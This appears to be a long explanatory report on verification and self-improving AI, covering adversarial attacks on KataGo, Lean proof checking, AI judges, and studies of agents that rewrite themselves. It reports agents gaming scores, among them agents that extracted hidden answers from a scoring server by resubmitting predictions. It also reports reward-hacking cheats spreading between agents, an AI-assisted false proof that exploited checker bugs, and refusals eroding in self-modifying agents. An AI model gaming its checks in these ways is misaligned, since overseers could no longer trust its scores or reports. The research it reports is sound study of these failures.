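Wang and colleagues' first adversary had beaten KataGo, which was playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. They blocked that trick with a fixed rule about passing, and the next adversary found the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then studied three more ambitious repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table, a search step is roughly one position that KataGo examines before it moves.

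| Repair | Against attacks it had met | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a small share of training games from positions with the ring attack | Defended well | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 search steps per move |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and a defender in turn | Lost only a few per cent of games | Lost 81% of games at 512 search steps per move |
| A different kind of neural network | Not applicable | Lost to ring attacks |

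KataGo's developer made the first repair. The 56% figure is for the May 2024 network. An earlier repaired network, from December 2023, also had a new kind of weakness. An adversary beat it in 91% of games, at 512 search steps per move, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing.

The adversary that beat the nine-round defender needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The repairs made attacks less reliable when the program searched deeply, but each repair worked much better against old attacks than against new ones. A fair test of a repair therefore needs an attacker trained against the repaired system.

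Since changing the type of network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spots doesn't lose games because of them. This is a reasonable guess, but they reached it by elimination and haven't shown it directly. Their tests end in May 2024, so the percentages may not hold for later versions of KataGo.

### Absolute Zero's self-made tasks

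A board game comes with its task built in, whereas a model that learns to program needs a supply of problems. Absolute Zero, a method that researchers led by Andrew Zhao introduced in 2025, has one language model invent the problems and solve them, with a program that runs Python code as the checker. There are three types of task:

- **Deduction:** given a program and an input, predict the output.
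- **Abduction:** given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them.

The checker first runs each proposed program to confirm that it works, avoids certain risky functions and gives the same output every time. The model then attempts the task. For an abduction task, the checker accepts any input that produces the right output. For an induction task, it tests the new program on examples that the model hasn't seen.

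The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, but nothing if every attempt fails. A task that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns the proposer 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns zero. This pushes the model towards tasks that it solves only some of the time, and these get harder as the model improves.

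After a model with seven billion parameters was trained in this way, without any tasks written by people, its average score on a set of coding and mathematics tests rose from about 40% to 50%. The model had already been pre-trained on a lot of human text and code, so "zero" refers only to the later stage of training.

Running the code gives a much more reliable reward than the majority votes and confidence scores of self-rewarded training, because a wrong answer is not rewarded just because it is common. In deduction and abduction tasks, a rewarded answer is correct for the given program, but in induction tasks, a rewarded program has only passed the examples tried and may be wrong on others. The training loop does not check whether the invented tasks are useful or safe to learn from.

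### What a proof checker certifies

Proof checkers come closest to giving such a guarantee for every case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Its examples include the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem.

A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof. The checker verifies that the proof establishes the statement, but does not check whether the statement matches what its author meant.

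Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

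That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the false version. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse. For example, a theorem about all numbers that are both above 3 and below 2 is true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would certify a proof of it.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from it.

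None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that the check works. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and a manuscript chosen at random would have had a 55% chance of having no code. The better reason to trust the checked results is that Lean would normally reject a formal proof that contained a sign error.

The code also has to prove what the paper claims. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

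For a simple theorem, a mathematician who knows Lean can compare the formal statement with the intended one in minutes. This is harder when the statement rests on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved, since a badly garbled version would probably be false and therefore impossible to prove.

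Running the checker can require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and when Xena's author tried to check it on his own computer, the computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

Checking a theorem in Lean also doesn't verify the written proof that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time. They argue that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement accurately expresses the theorem, the theorem is still proved, because Lean has checked some valid proof of it. But people who want to learn why the theorem is true will read the written proof, which Lean hasn't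 checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Like Rice's theorem, the result concerns all possible cases, so it doesn't prevent a careful person from confirming a particular translation.

### When the proof checker is wrong

A proof checker is itself a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies proofs. Lean's developers received a report of the bug on 28 July and had a fix ready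 an hour later.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer wrote in a different language. Nanoda made the check that Lean missed, but an unrelated bug let the proof through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen a recent report of nanoda's bug.

This result is a problem for anyone who relies on several checkers at once, because, like the two obstacle detectors in fog, they can fail together far more often than their separate error rates suggest. Here, a system searching for a proof that passes can target the flaws in both checkers at once. The second checker still made a false proof harder to find, since the proof had to exploit two separate bugs.

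In October, Lean began shipping with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent and doesn't cover compiler bugs. The developers therefore wrote a second version in another programming language, so that a compiler bug would have to affect both versions to go undetected. No other checker in this section has such strong assurances of its own correctness.

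### Agents on an open research problem

Most research has no proof checker, but some of it has a score. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The problem stands in for people who have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times as large as the student. They measured success as

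gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on true answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that recovers half the gap is right 70% of the time.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated environment, proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned the score. In judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the agents recovered 97% of the gap within five days. Two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same task and recovered 23%.

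The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. The researchers had also limited themselves to tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Even so, $22 an hour is cheap for research, and the difference in results is too large to dismiss.

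The work depended on people, who chose the problem, built the data sets, defined the score and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without these separate directions, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of idea and made slower progress.

The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted. On a coding task, they were supposed to judge programs with the teacher's help, but they ran the programs instead. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. They also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server. When a question has only two possible answers, an agent can find the correct one by changing its prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rises or falls. In principle, n + 1 submissions reveal all the answers to a test of n questions. The agents used this method on the five questions they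 were least sure of.

Limiting submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on, but unlimited scoring still let the agents tune their methods to the test. Results on new data are therefore better evidence. The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks, while another leading method worked on mathematics but failed on coding.

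Wen and colleagues then tried one idea, which had recovered 78% of the gap, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which could be due to chance. They didn't try the idea that had recovered 97%, so the result doesn't show that the best method fails on large models. They suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough. There is no evidence yet that the main result carries over to large models.

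Anthropic has since had Claude train models to reduce failures such as deception and flattery, and used public benchmarks to score the results. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is more encouraging, but it still falls short of a test on a commercial model.

### AI judges

When neither a proof checker nor a numerical score is available, developers often use a language model as the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge. The model wrote four answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Training made it more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou kept the correct answers aside to measure whether the model's answers were actually correct.

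The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded agreement with the true answer and changed nothing else, approval and accuracy did not diverge, which shows that the judge caused the problem.

The possible damage depends on how often the model is right. Let a be its accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. The judge then approves a·t + (1 − a)·f of all answers, and the gap between approval and accuracy is

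(1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the accuracy. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. At 90% the limit is 10 points.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the models could reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was 9 to 13 points. The dramatic figures therefore apply to models working near the limit of their ability, which is where people would most want help with checking. Even there, the drift isn't certain, since it appeared in only three of five runs with a model from another family.

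Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. In one run, judges from three different model families unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after. The judges' errors, like those of the two Lean checkers, weren't independent, and all three judges tended to accept answers that looked plausible.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. In a test on 128 problems, a judge that Zhou told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. The same judge accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. When a judge that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer provided the reward in training, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

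But this fix requires the judge to solve the problem itself, which gives up the advantage of checking an answer over producing one. The judge therefore can't reliably supervise work that is beyond its ability. On coding problems, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. The fix also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most business decisions.

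### How accepted cheating spreads between agents

An imperfect checker can do more damage when agents see one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, with the design and predictions registered in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

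Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without that sentence.

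He then planted cheats marked "accepted" in the record. The effect was large in three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. This doesn't settle which company's models are safer, because in another 2026 study that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

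Agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance suggests that cheating is allowed, or because it shows them how to pass. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so acceptance does affect copying. But copying was still common when only the method was left to copy. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A good checker can therefore keep a bad submission out of the final product but leave it where other agents will learn from it.

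Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to start it, and the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. However, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. By contrast, 70% of agents that stayed in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated. The effect seems to depend mostly on what is in an agent's current context, so starting a new conversation may remove much of it.

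Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately broken test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results show how cheating spreads but give little evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work.

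Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. That would help against programs that memorise the visible answers, but it might not catch the cheats in his own experiments, because a program that returns a wrong value for one input can be correct for all the others. The hidden tests would have to include that input with the right answer, and somebody would first have to notice that the visible test was wrong.

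## Experiments on whether safety survives self-modification

In a self-modifying agent, a checker's scores can also determine which version is kept. If the scores measure only how well each version does its job, a version that has lost a safeguard can still be kept. Researchers have measured this in several small systems and tested which rules for accepting and replacing versions prevent it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

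Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025 as a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is a program that directs a language model, and it contains the instructions, editing tools and working steps. The language model itself stays fixed. The system starts with one simple coding agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

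1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model studies the parent's failed tasks and suggests an improvement, and the parent edits a copy of its own code to make it.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and software tests score its work.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

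The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better agent later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in published software, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 31%. The developers also reported that some agents raised a score without solving the underlying problem.

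Editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. But people wrote the tests and the rule for picking parents, and the agents can't change either. The tests measure only programming, so an agent that stopped refusing harmful requests would keep its place in the archive as long as it wrote good code.

### What agents lose as they improve

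Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they improve. The agents changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps that produces an answer). The researchers sent the agents the same 160 requests for malicious code before and after each type of change except changes to tools.

| What changed | Model | Refused before | Refused after |
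|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion parameters | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 46.3% | 11.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 36.3% | 5.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o counted a response as a refusal only if it clearly declined and contained no code. The last two rows show roughly how much the set-up matters. The same unchanged model refused 36.3% of the requests in one set-up and 46.3% in the other, a difference of ten points, which is much smaller than the falls of 31 and 34 points.

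The newest model in the study, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and most of the self-trained models started from ones released in 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The experiments also give some idea of how the losses happen.

**Weights.** The self-trained models in the table used Absolute Zero, the method in which a model invents its own programming tasks. They and two related models also scored lower on three general safety tests. On the largest test, which has about 21,000 questions, the share of safe responses fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points. A separate model built for that test judged the responses.

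The invented tasks contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues also trained the original 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate the correct solutions from its self-training. On another safety test, 71% of the original model's responses were safe, compared with 64% after self-training and 52% after imitation training. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken refusals. The loss may therefore come from further training in general, and the experiment doesn't show that self-training harms safety more than other kinds of training.

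The researchers also tested an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. After self-training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of the test cases, up from 39.5%. It had also become much better at using software, so some of the increase may come from harmful tasks that it had previously tried and failed to complete. But it also stopped refusing some requests, such as one to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers.

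**Memory.** The agent refused fewer harmful requests even though the model's weights had not changed. It worked on 50 software problems over three rounds and kept summaries of strategies that had succeeded. With these summaries in its context, it solved 60% of the problems instead of 46%, but it refused only 54.4% of 160 harmful requests instead of 99.4%. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

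However, the later prompt also told the agent to use the notes to complete the current task, which may itself have encouraged it to comply. When the prompt described the notes as "for reference only", refusals rose to 66.9%, so the wording accounts for at least part of the effect. A comparison with equally long but irrelevant notes would help to separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of a longer prompt.

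In another experiment, the researchers gave agents a record of past customer service in which refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of company policy 2% of the time. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund. In one run of 40 such cases across sales, service, medicine and finance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded inappropriately in 39 and GPT-5 in 14. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the responses in that run, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases for each model. Without the record, no model responded inappropriately.

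The researchers wrote those records to be misleading, so the figures show how strongly a bad memory can influence an agent but not how often agents form one. In a separate simulation, an agent formed a bad memory by itself when it received a high rating for an unjustified refund. Its unsafe responses rose sharply soon afterwards, around the 60th of 100 interactions.

A 20-round automatic search found a workflow that raised the system's score on programming problems. The workflow generated three answers and then chose or combined them. But the final step tended to favor the most complete answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

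If each of the three attempts had independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the final step had always chosen an answer over a refusal, the system would have refused only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. But generating several answers and keeping the fullest would weaken refusals in any model that refuses inconsistently, including a current one.

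**Tools.** The researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair invited the agent to write a tool, and the second gave it a reason to reuse that tool where doing so could be dangerous. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack archive files, then have reason to use it on an archive that could write files outside the intended folder. On average, eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Agents were also given software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The highest rate at which any agent refused these projects was 7.3%, or 69% when agents were explicitly told to check for safety. The experiments show that agents write and adopt insecure tools, but not that self-modification made the agents less careful, because there was no earlier version to compare them with.

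Simple remedies helped only partly. For one self-trained model, extra training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the original 64%. A warning in the final step of the workflow raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%.

### Monitoring for drift

Developers can also try to detect such losses as they happen. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three safeguards. The first is a drift index that tracks changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical pattern of a model's outputs. The second checks that outputs meet fixed constraints, such as that code is valid and answers don't invent facts. The third estimates the risk that a new round of changes will undo earlier gains.

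The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on 189 tasks. Scores rose by 18% in programming and 17% in mathematics, with no violations of the constraints. On questions about common misconceptions, scores rose by only 4%, and the checks recorded 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. Yet the drift index, a general measure of change, averaged 0.354 on these questions, well below the alarm level of 0.44. A model can invent a fact without changing its general style or subject, so a specific check for fabrication is more useful here than the drift index.

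The main results cover only runs with the safeguards switched on, so they don't show how much the safeguards helped. Sahoo and colleagues also report the share of tasks on which the process settled as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Their count, 173 of 189, matches the higher figure, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat their more detailed statistics with caution.

### A permission check that goes out of date

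A program can become unsafe without drifting if the rules around it change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. In their experiments, a fixed language model, called the editor, repeatedly rewrites a small program that must check for permission before it acts. The editor usually tries to reduce the resources the program uses without weakening its checks.

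The original program checks with the permission service before every action. In one set of experiments, a full check used 12 units and the action used 1, so ten requests under the same permission used 130. The editor can avoid most of this by making the program store the first result and then check only whether the permission's version number has changed, which takes 1 unit. Ten requests then use about 32 units. The new program passes every test, because any change to a permission also changes its version number.

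The service then introduces delegated permissions, so an employee's access can depend on a manager's. Revoking the manager's access now also ends the employee's, but it doesn't change the version number of the employee's permission, so the modified program keeps acting for the employee. The original would have stopped at the next request.

The earlier tests were correct, but they relied on an assumption about version numbers that no longer held. The two-gate rule would not have prevented this failure either, because its guarantee holds only if the examples always come from the same distribution.

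### Old scores and current rules

An archive may already contain a safe replacement, but the system still has to choose it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it would, using OpenEvolve, an open-source program that searches for better code, and the parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine that pick parents, update the archive and calculate scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as editors in 48 separate histories. After eight rounds, the researchers changed the permission rules and supplied new tests.

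In 22 of the 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program until the experiment ended at round 100, although each archive contained a correct one. GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor in all 22. The system ranked programs by the scores recorded when it first tested them. In one history, it kept choosing a program from round 3, which had scored 0.108 under the old rules but would have scored zero under the new ones, instead of correct programs from rounds 9 and 13.

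The researchers then re-tested the stored programs in copies of the same histories and let the search continue. The table shows the results for the 48 histories after 60 rounds. A program is fully correct only if it also carries out permitted work, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

| | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
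|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores kept | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Scores refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The original tests used the same kinds of situations as the tests that guided selection. The independent tests combined events in new ways and exposed faults that re-testing had missed. One program stored separate answers for requests A and B but only one version number for both. After a permission changed, checking A updated the shared number, which made the outdated answer for B look current. The original tests never produced that sequence of events.

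In a similar experiment with Casbin, a widely used permission program, the system kept an unsafe program in 12 of 24 histories. These failures appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 22 histories don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is generally the more dangerous editor. As before, re-testing led the system to a correct program in every history.

### Which program runs and which one the editor revises

A self-modifying system has to choose which program to run now and which to revise next, and the two can differ. Zhang and colleagues tested these choices separately in another 72 histories, with 432 program selections after the rules changed.

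When the system re-tested only the programs it was about to revise, it never revised an unsafe one. But it still chose an unsafe program to run 132 times out of 432, the same number as with no re-testing. When it re-tested only the programs it was about to run, it never ran one that was unsafe on the original tests, though the editor sometimes revised unsafe programs. To protect users, the system therefore has to re-test programs before running them.

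Systems recovered faster when editors revised the original correct program instead of the failed one. The experiment compared the two starting points on the same 42 failures. After six rounds, 14 histories were still unsafe when editors started from the failed program, and only one was when they started from the original. Editors that start from the failed program may preserve the assumption that caused the fault. Most of the difference came from Qwen3 Coder, a weaker editor. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired nearly all the failed programs from either starting point.

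### When every candidate fails

Many systems keep the current program unless a better one passes the tests. This rule is sensible when the current program works, but sometimes the current program and all its proposed replacements fail. The rule then leaves a program running that is known to be unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues found 14 such cases among the first repair attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the current program restored safety in none of them, while returning to the original program restored it in all 14. This result was almost certain in advance because the researchers had ensured the original was correct, so the experiment is more useful as evidence that such cases occur. In a separate set of 198 histories, there were 346 instances in which the system kept a program it had just rejected, nearly always with Qwen3 Coder as the editor.

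Even an old version with a good record may be unsafe to restore. After the rules changed in the 72 histories, the researchers took the latest program from each history that had passed all the old tests and checked it against the new rules. Of these programs, 20 were unsafe and 15 made other errors. A rollback (a return to an earlier version) should therefore use only a version that passes the current tests.

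If no version passes, the remaining safe option is to pause. In 24 histories, the researchers introduced a requirement that every stored program failed, including the original. The editors found a correct program within one round in 23 histories and within two rounds in the other. A system that paused took no unauthorised actions in the meantime, while one that kept the current program ran an unsafe version for one round. Pausing has drawbacks, and some services can't stop.

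Rollback is also harder in an agent that learns from its own history. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the source of an unsafe habit may not remove the habit from skills or models the agent derived from that source. An operator who deletes a bad memory must then find everything that depends on it, which requires a record of where each later change came from.

### The cost of testing every version

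Strict testing reduced the efficiency gains but didn't eliminate them. In the largest experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with 288 starting points, programs that had to pass every test in every round used about 43% fewer resources to run than the originals, and all 288 were fully correct. With only partial testing in the first three rounds, the reduction reached 61%, but only 193 programs were fully correct. Some of the extra reduction came from skipping necessary checks.

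These figures leave out the cost of the tests. When each new version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the new version saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost, including tests, was about 37% below that of the original program. Frequent changes to a rarely used agent may therefore save less than it costs to test them properly, which is a good reason to avoid making them.

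A test at the end can't replace tests along the way, because it can miss unsafe programs that ran earlier. In one experiment, all 66 histories edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with correct programs, but an unsafe program had run at some point in 39 of them.

### What the permission experiments assume

The editors in these experiments never changed, and they couldn't alter the tests or the rules for choosing programs. The experiments therefore cover agents that keep their changes, but not full recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues also supplied a correct starting program, correct rules and a reliable checker, and they gave the system new tests as soon as the permission rules changed. In a real company, somebody would first have to notice that a new feature had broken an old assumption, and the agent could act unsafely until then.

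The tasks were small as well, and most of the tests covered situations the researchers had planned for. In a more realistic customer service simulation, they found no clear sign that self-modification caused unauthorised actions. After customers withdrew their consent, agents revised for efficiency still proposed a forbidden action in 14 of 168 cases, compared with 16 before the revisions. The permission experiments are good evidence of how a known fault can survive, but they don't show how often self-modifying agents develop one.

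### Robots that rewrite their own instructions

Robots make testing and rollback harder. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a 2026 review by Luo, Bai and colleagues, notes that each trial takes up robot time and causes wear, and that a sensor may wrongly report success. Restoring old software doesn't repair an object the robot has broken. The review found several robots that had improved their behaviour or their way of learning, but no study that had isolated a gain from recursion.

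*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) uses a simulated arm that moves objects on a table, to avoid physical damage. A fixed language model controls the arm, and only the rules and facts in its instructions can change. Every number in a fact must come from a measurement the robot made. The system accepts new instructions only if the robot completes at least three more validation trials with them than with the current ones and has no more unsafe trials. A trial is unsafe if any part of the arm or gripper touches the table. The researchers fixed this condition before the runs, and the system cannot change it or the tests.

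With its original instructions, the system succeeded in 42 of 99 trials on kinds of task it had never practised. With instructions it wrote for itself, it succeeded in 60 to 84 trials in each of five runs. Under a simpler procedure that accepted every change, successes fell from 42 to 24, even though practice results were still improving in the third of the four rounds. The comparison removed several safeguards at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

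The gains came mostly from making fewer requests to the language model, since each trial allowed only 14. The agent learned to plan a whole pick-up and placement in one request and to skip observations whose results it already had. Skipping an observation is much like reusing a stored permission check, and it carries the same risk that something has changed since the result was stored.

The system could also rewrite the guidance it used to propose new instructions. At first, it filled the guidance with details about this particular robot arm, and none of the rewrites passed. The researchers then required the guidance to apply to any robot, and the system accepted one rewrite. In new runs, instructions produced with the rewritten guidance succeeded more often. On one set of tasks, they succeeded in 229 of 297 trials, compared with 166 for the original guidance. But each version was tested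 in only three runs, too few to rule out chance.

The new guidance also failed a safety condition that Yang and Xu had set in advance, because the resulting agents touched the table in two trials, while those from the old guidance never did. The comparison is a little unfair, since two of the three runs with the old guidance ended with the original instructions, which had never caused a contact. Both contacts came from the same agent, in 198 trials, a rate of about 1%. If trials are independent, an agent with that rate would complete the 72 validation trials without a contact about half the time. Even a safety condition that the system can't change can therefore miss unsafe behavior if the trials are too few or too similar.

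Across the tests on unfamiliar tasks, improved agents touched the table seven times, always with a part of the gripper that extends 12 millimetres below the tip. The robot's tools report only the position of the tip, so the agent could not measure the danger or write it into its instructions. Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm's movements should keep the gripper clear of the table, whatever instructions the agent writes for itself.

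## Measurements and expert views on AI that develops AI

The self-modifying agents in those experiments rewrote the code and instructions around a language model that stayed fixed. AI companies now use their models to help build the next models. In 1965 I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no AI could yet do the whole job of building a new model, but some parts of it already run without people.

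*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a small demonstration. Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory and AI, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for a better model, it tried and tested various improvements by itself. The new model was far weaker than the system that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Carrying out the steps of training a model is no longer the main obstacle. The harder question is whether an AI can build something better than itself, and most of the evidence on that is inside AI companies.

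### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines that its software could trace to Claude |
| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Lines of code |
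| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months before | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model judged each session |
| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | A Claude model compared them at 129 chosen moments |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Running time, with fixed correctness checks |

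Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its main codebase. The 80% probably understates Claude's share of the lines, because the tracing has gaps and other programs generated some of the remaining lines. The figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, since engineers still supplied the goals and directed and reviewed what Claude wrote. It also doesn't show how much code was merged without anyone reading it, which is what "unattended" would mean here.

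Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why. If coding takes up a share f of the work and becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/[(1 − f) + f/k]

If an engineer spends half the day coding, doing that part eight times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed.

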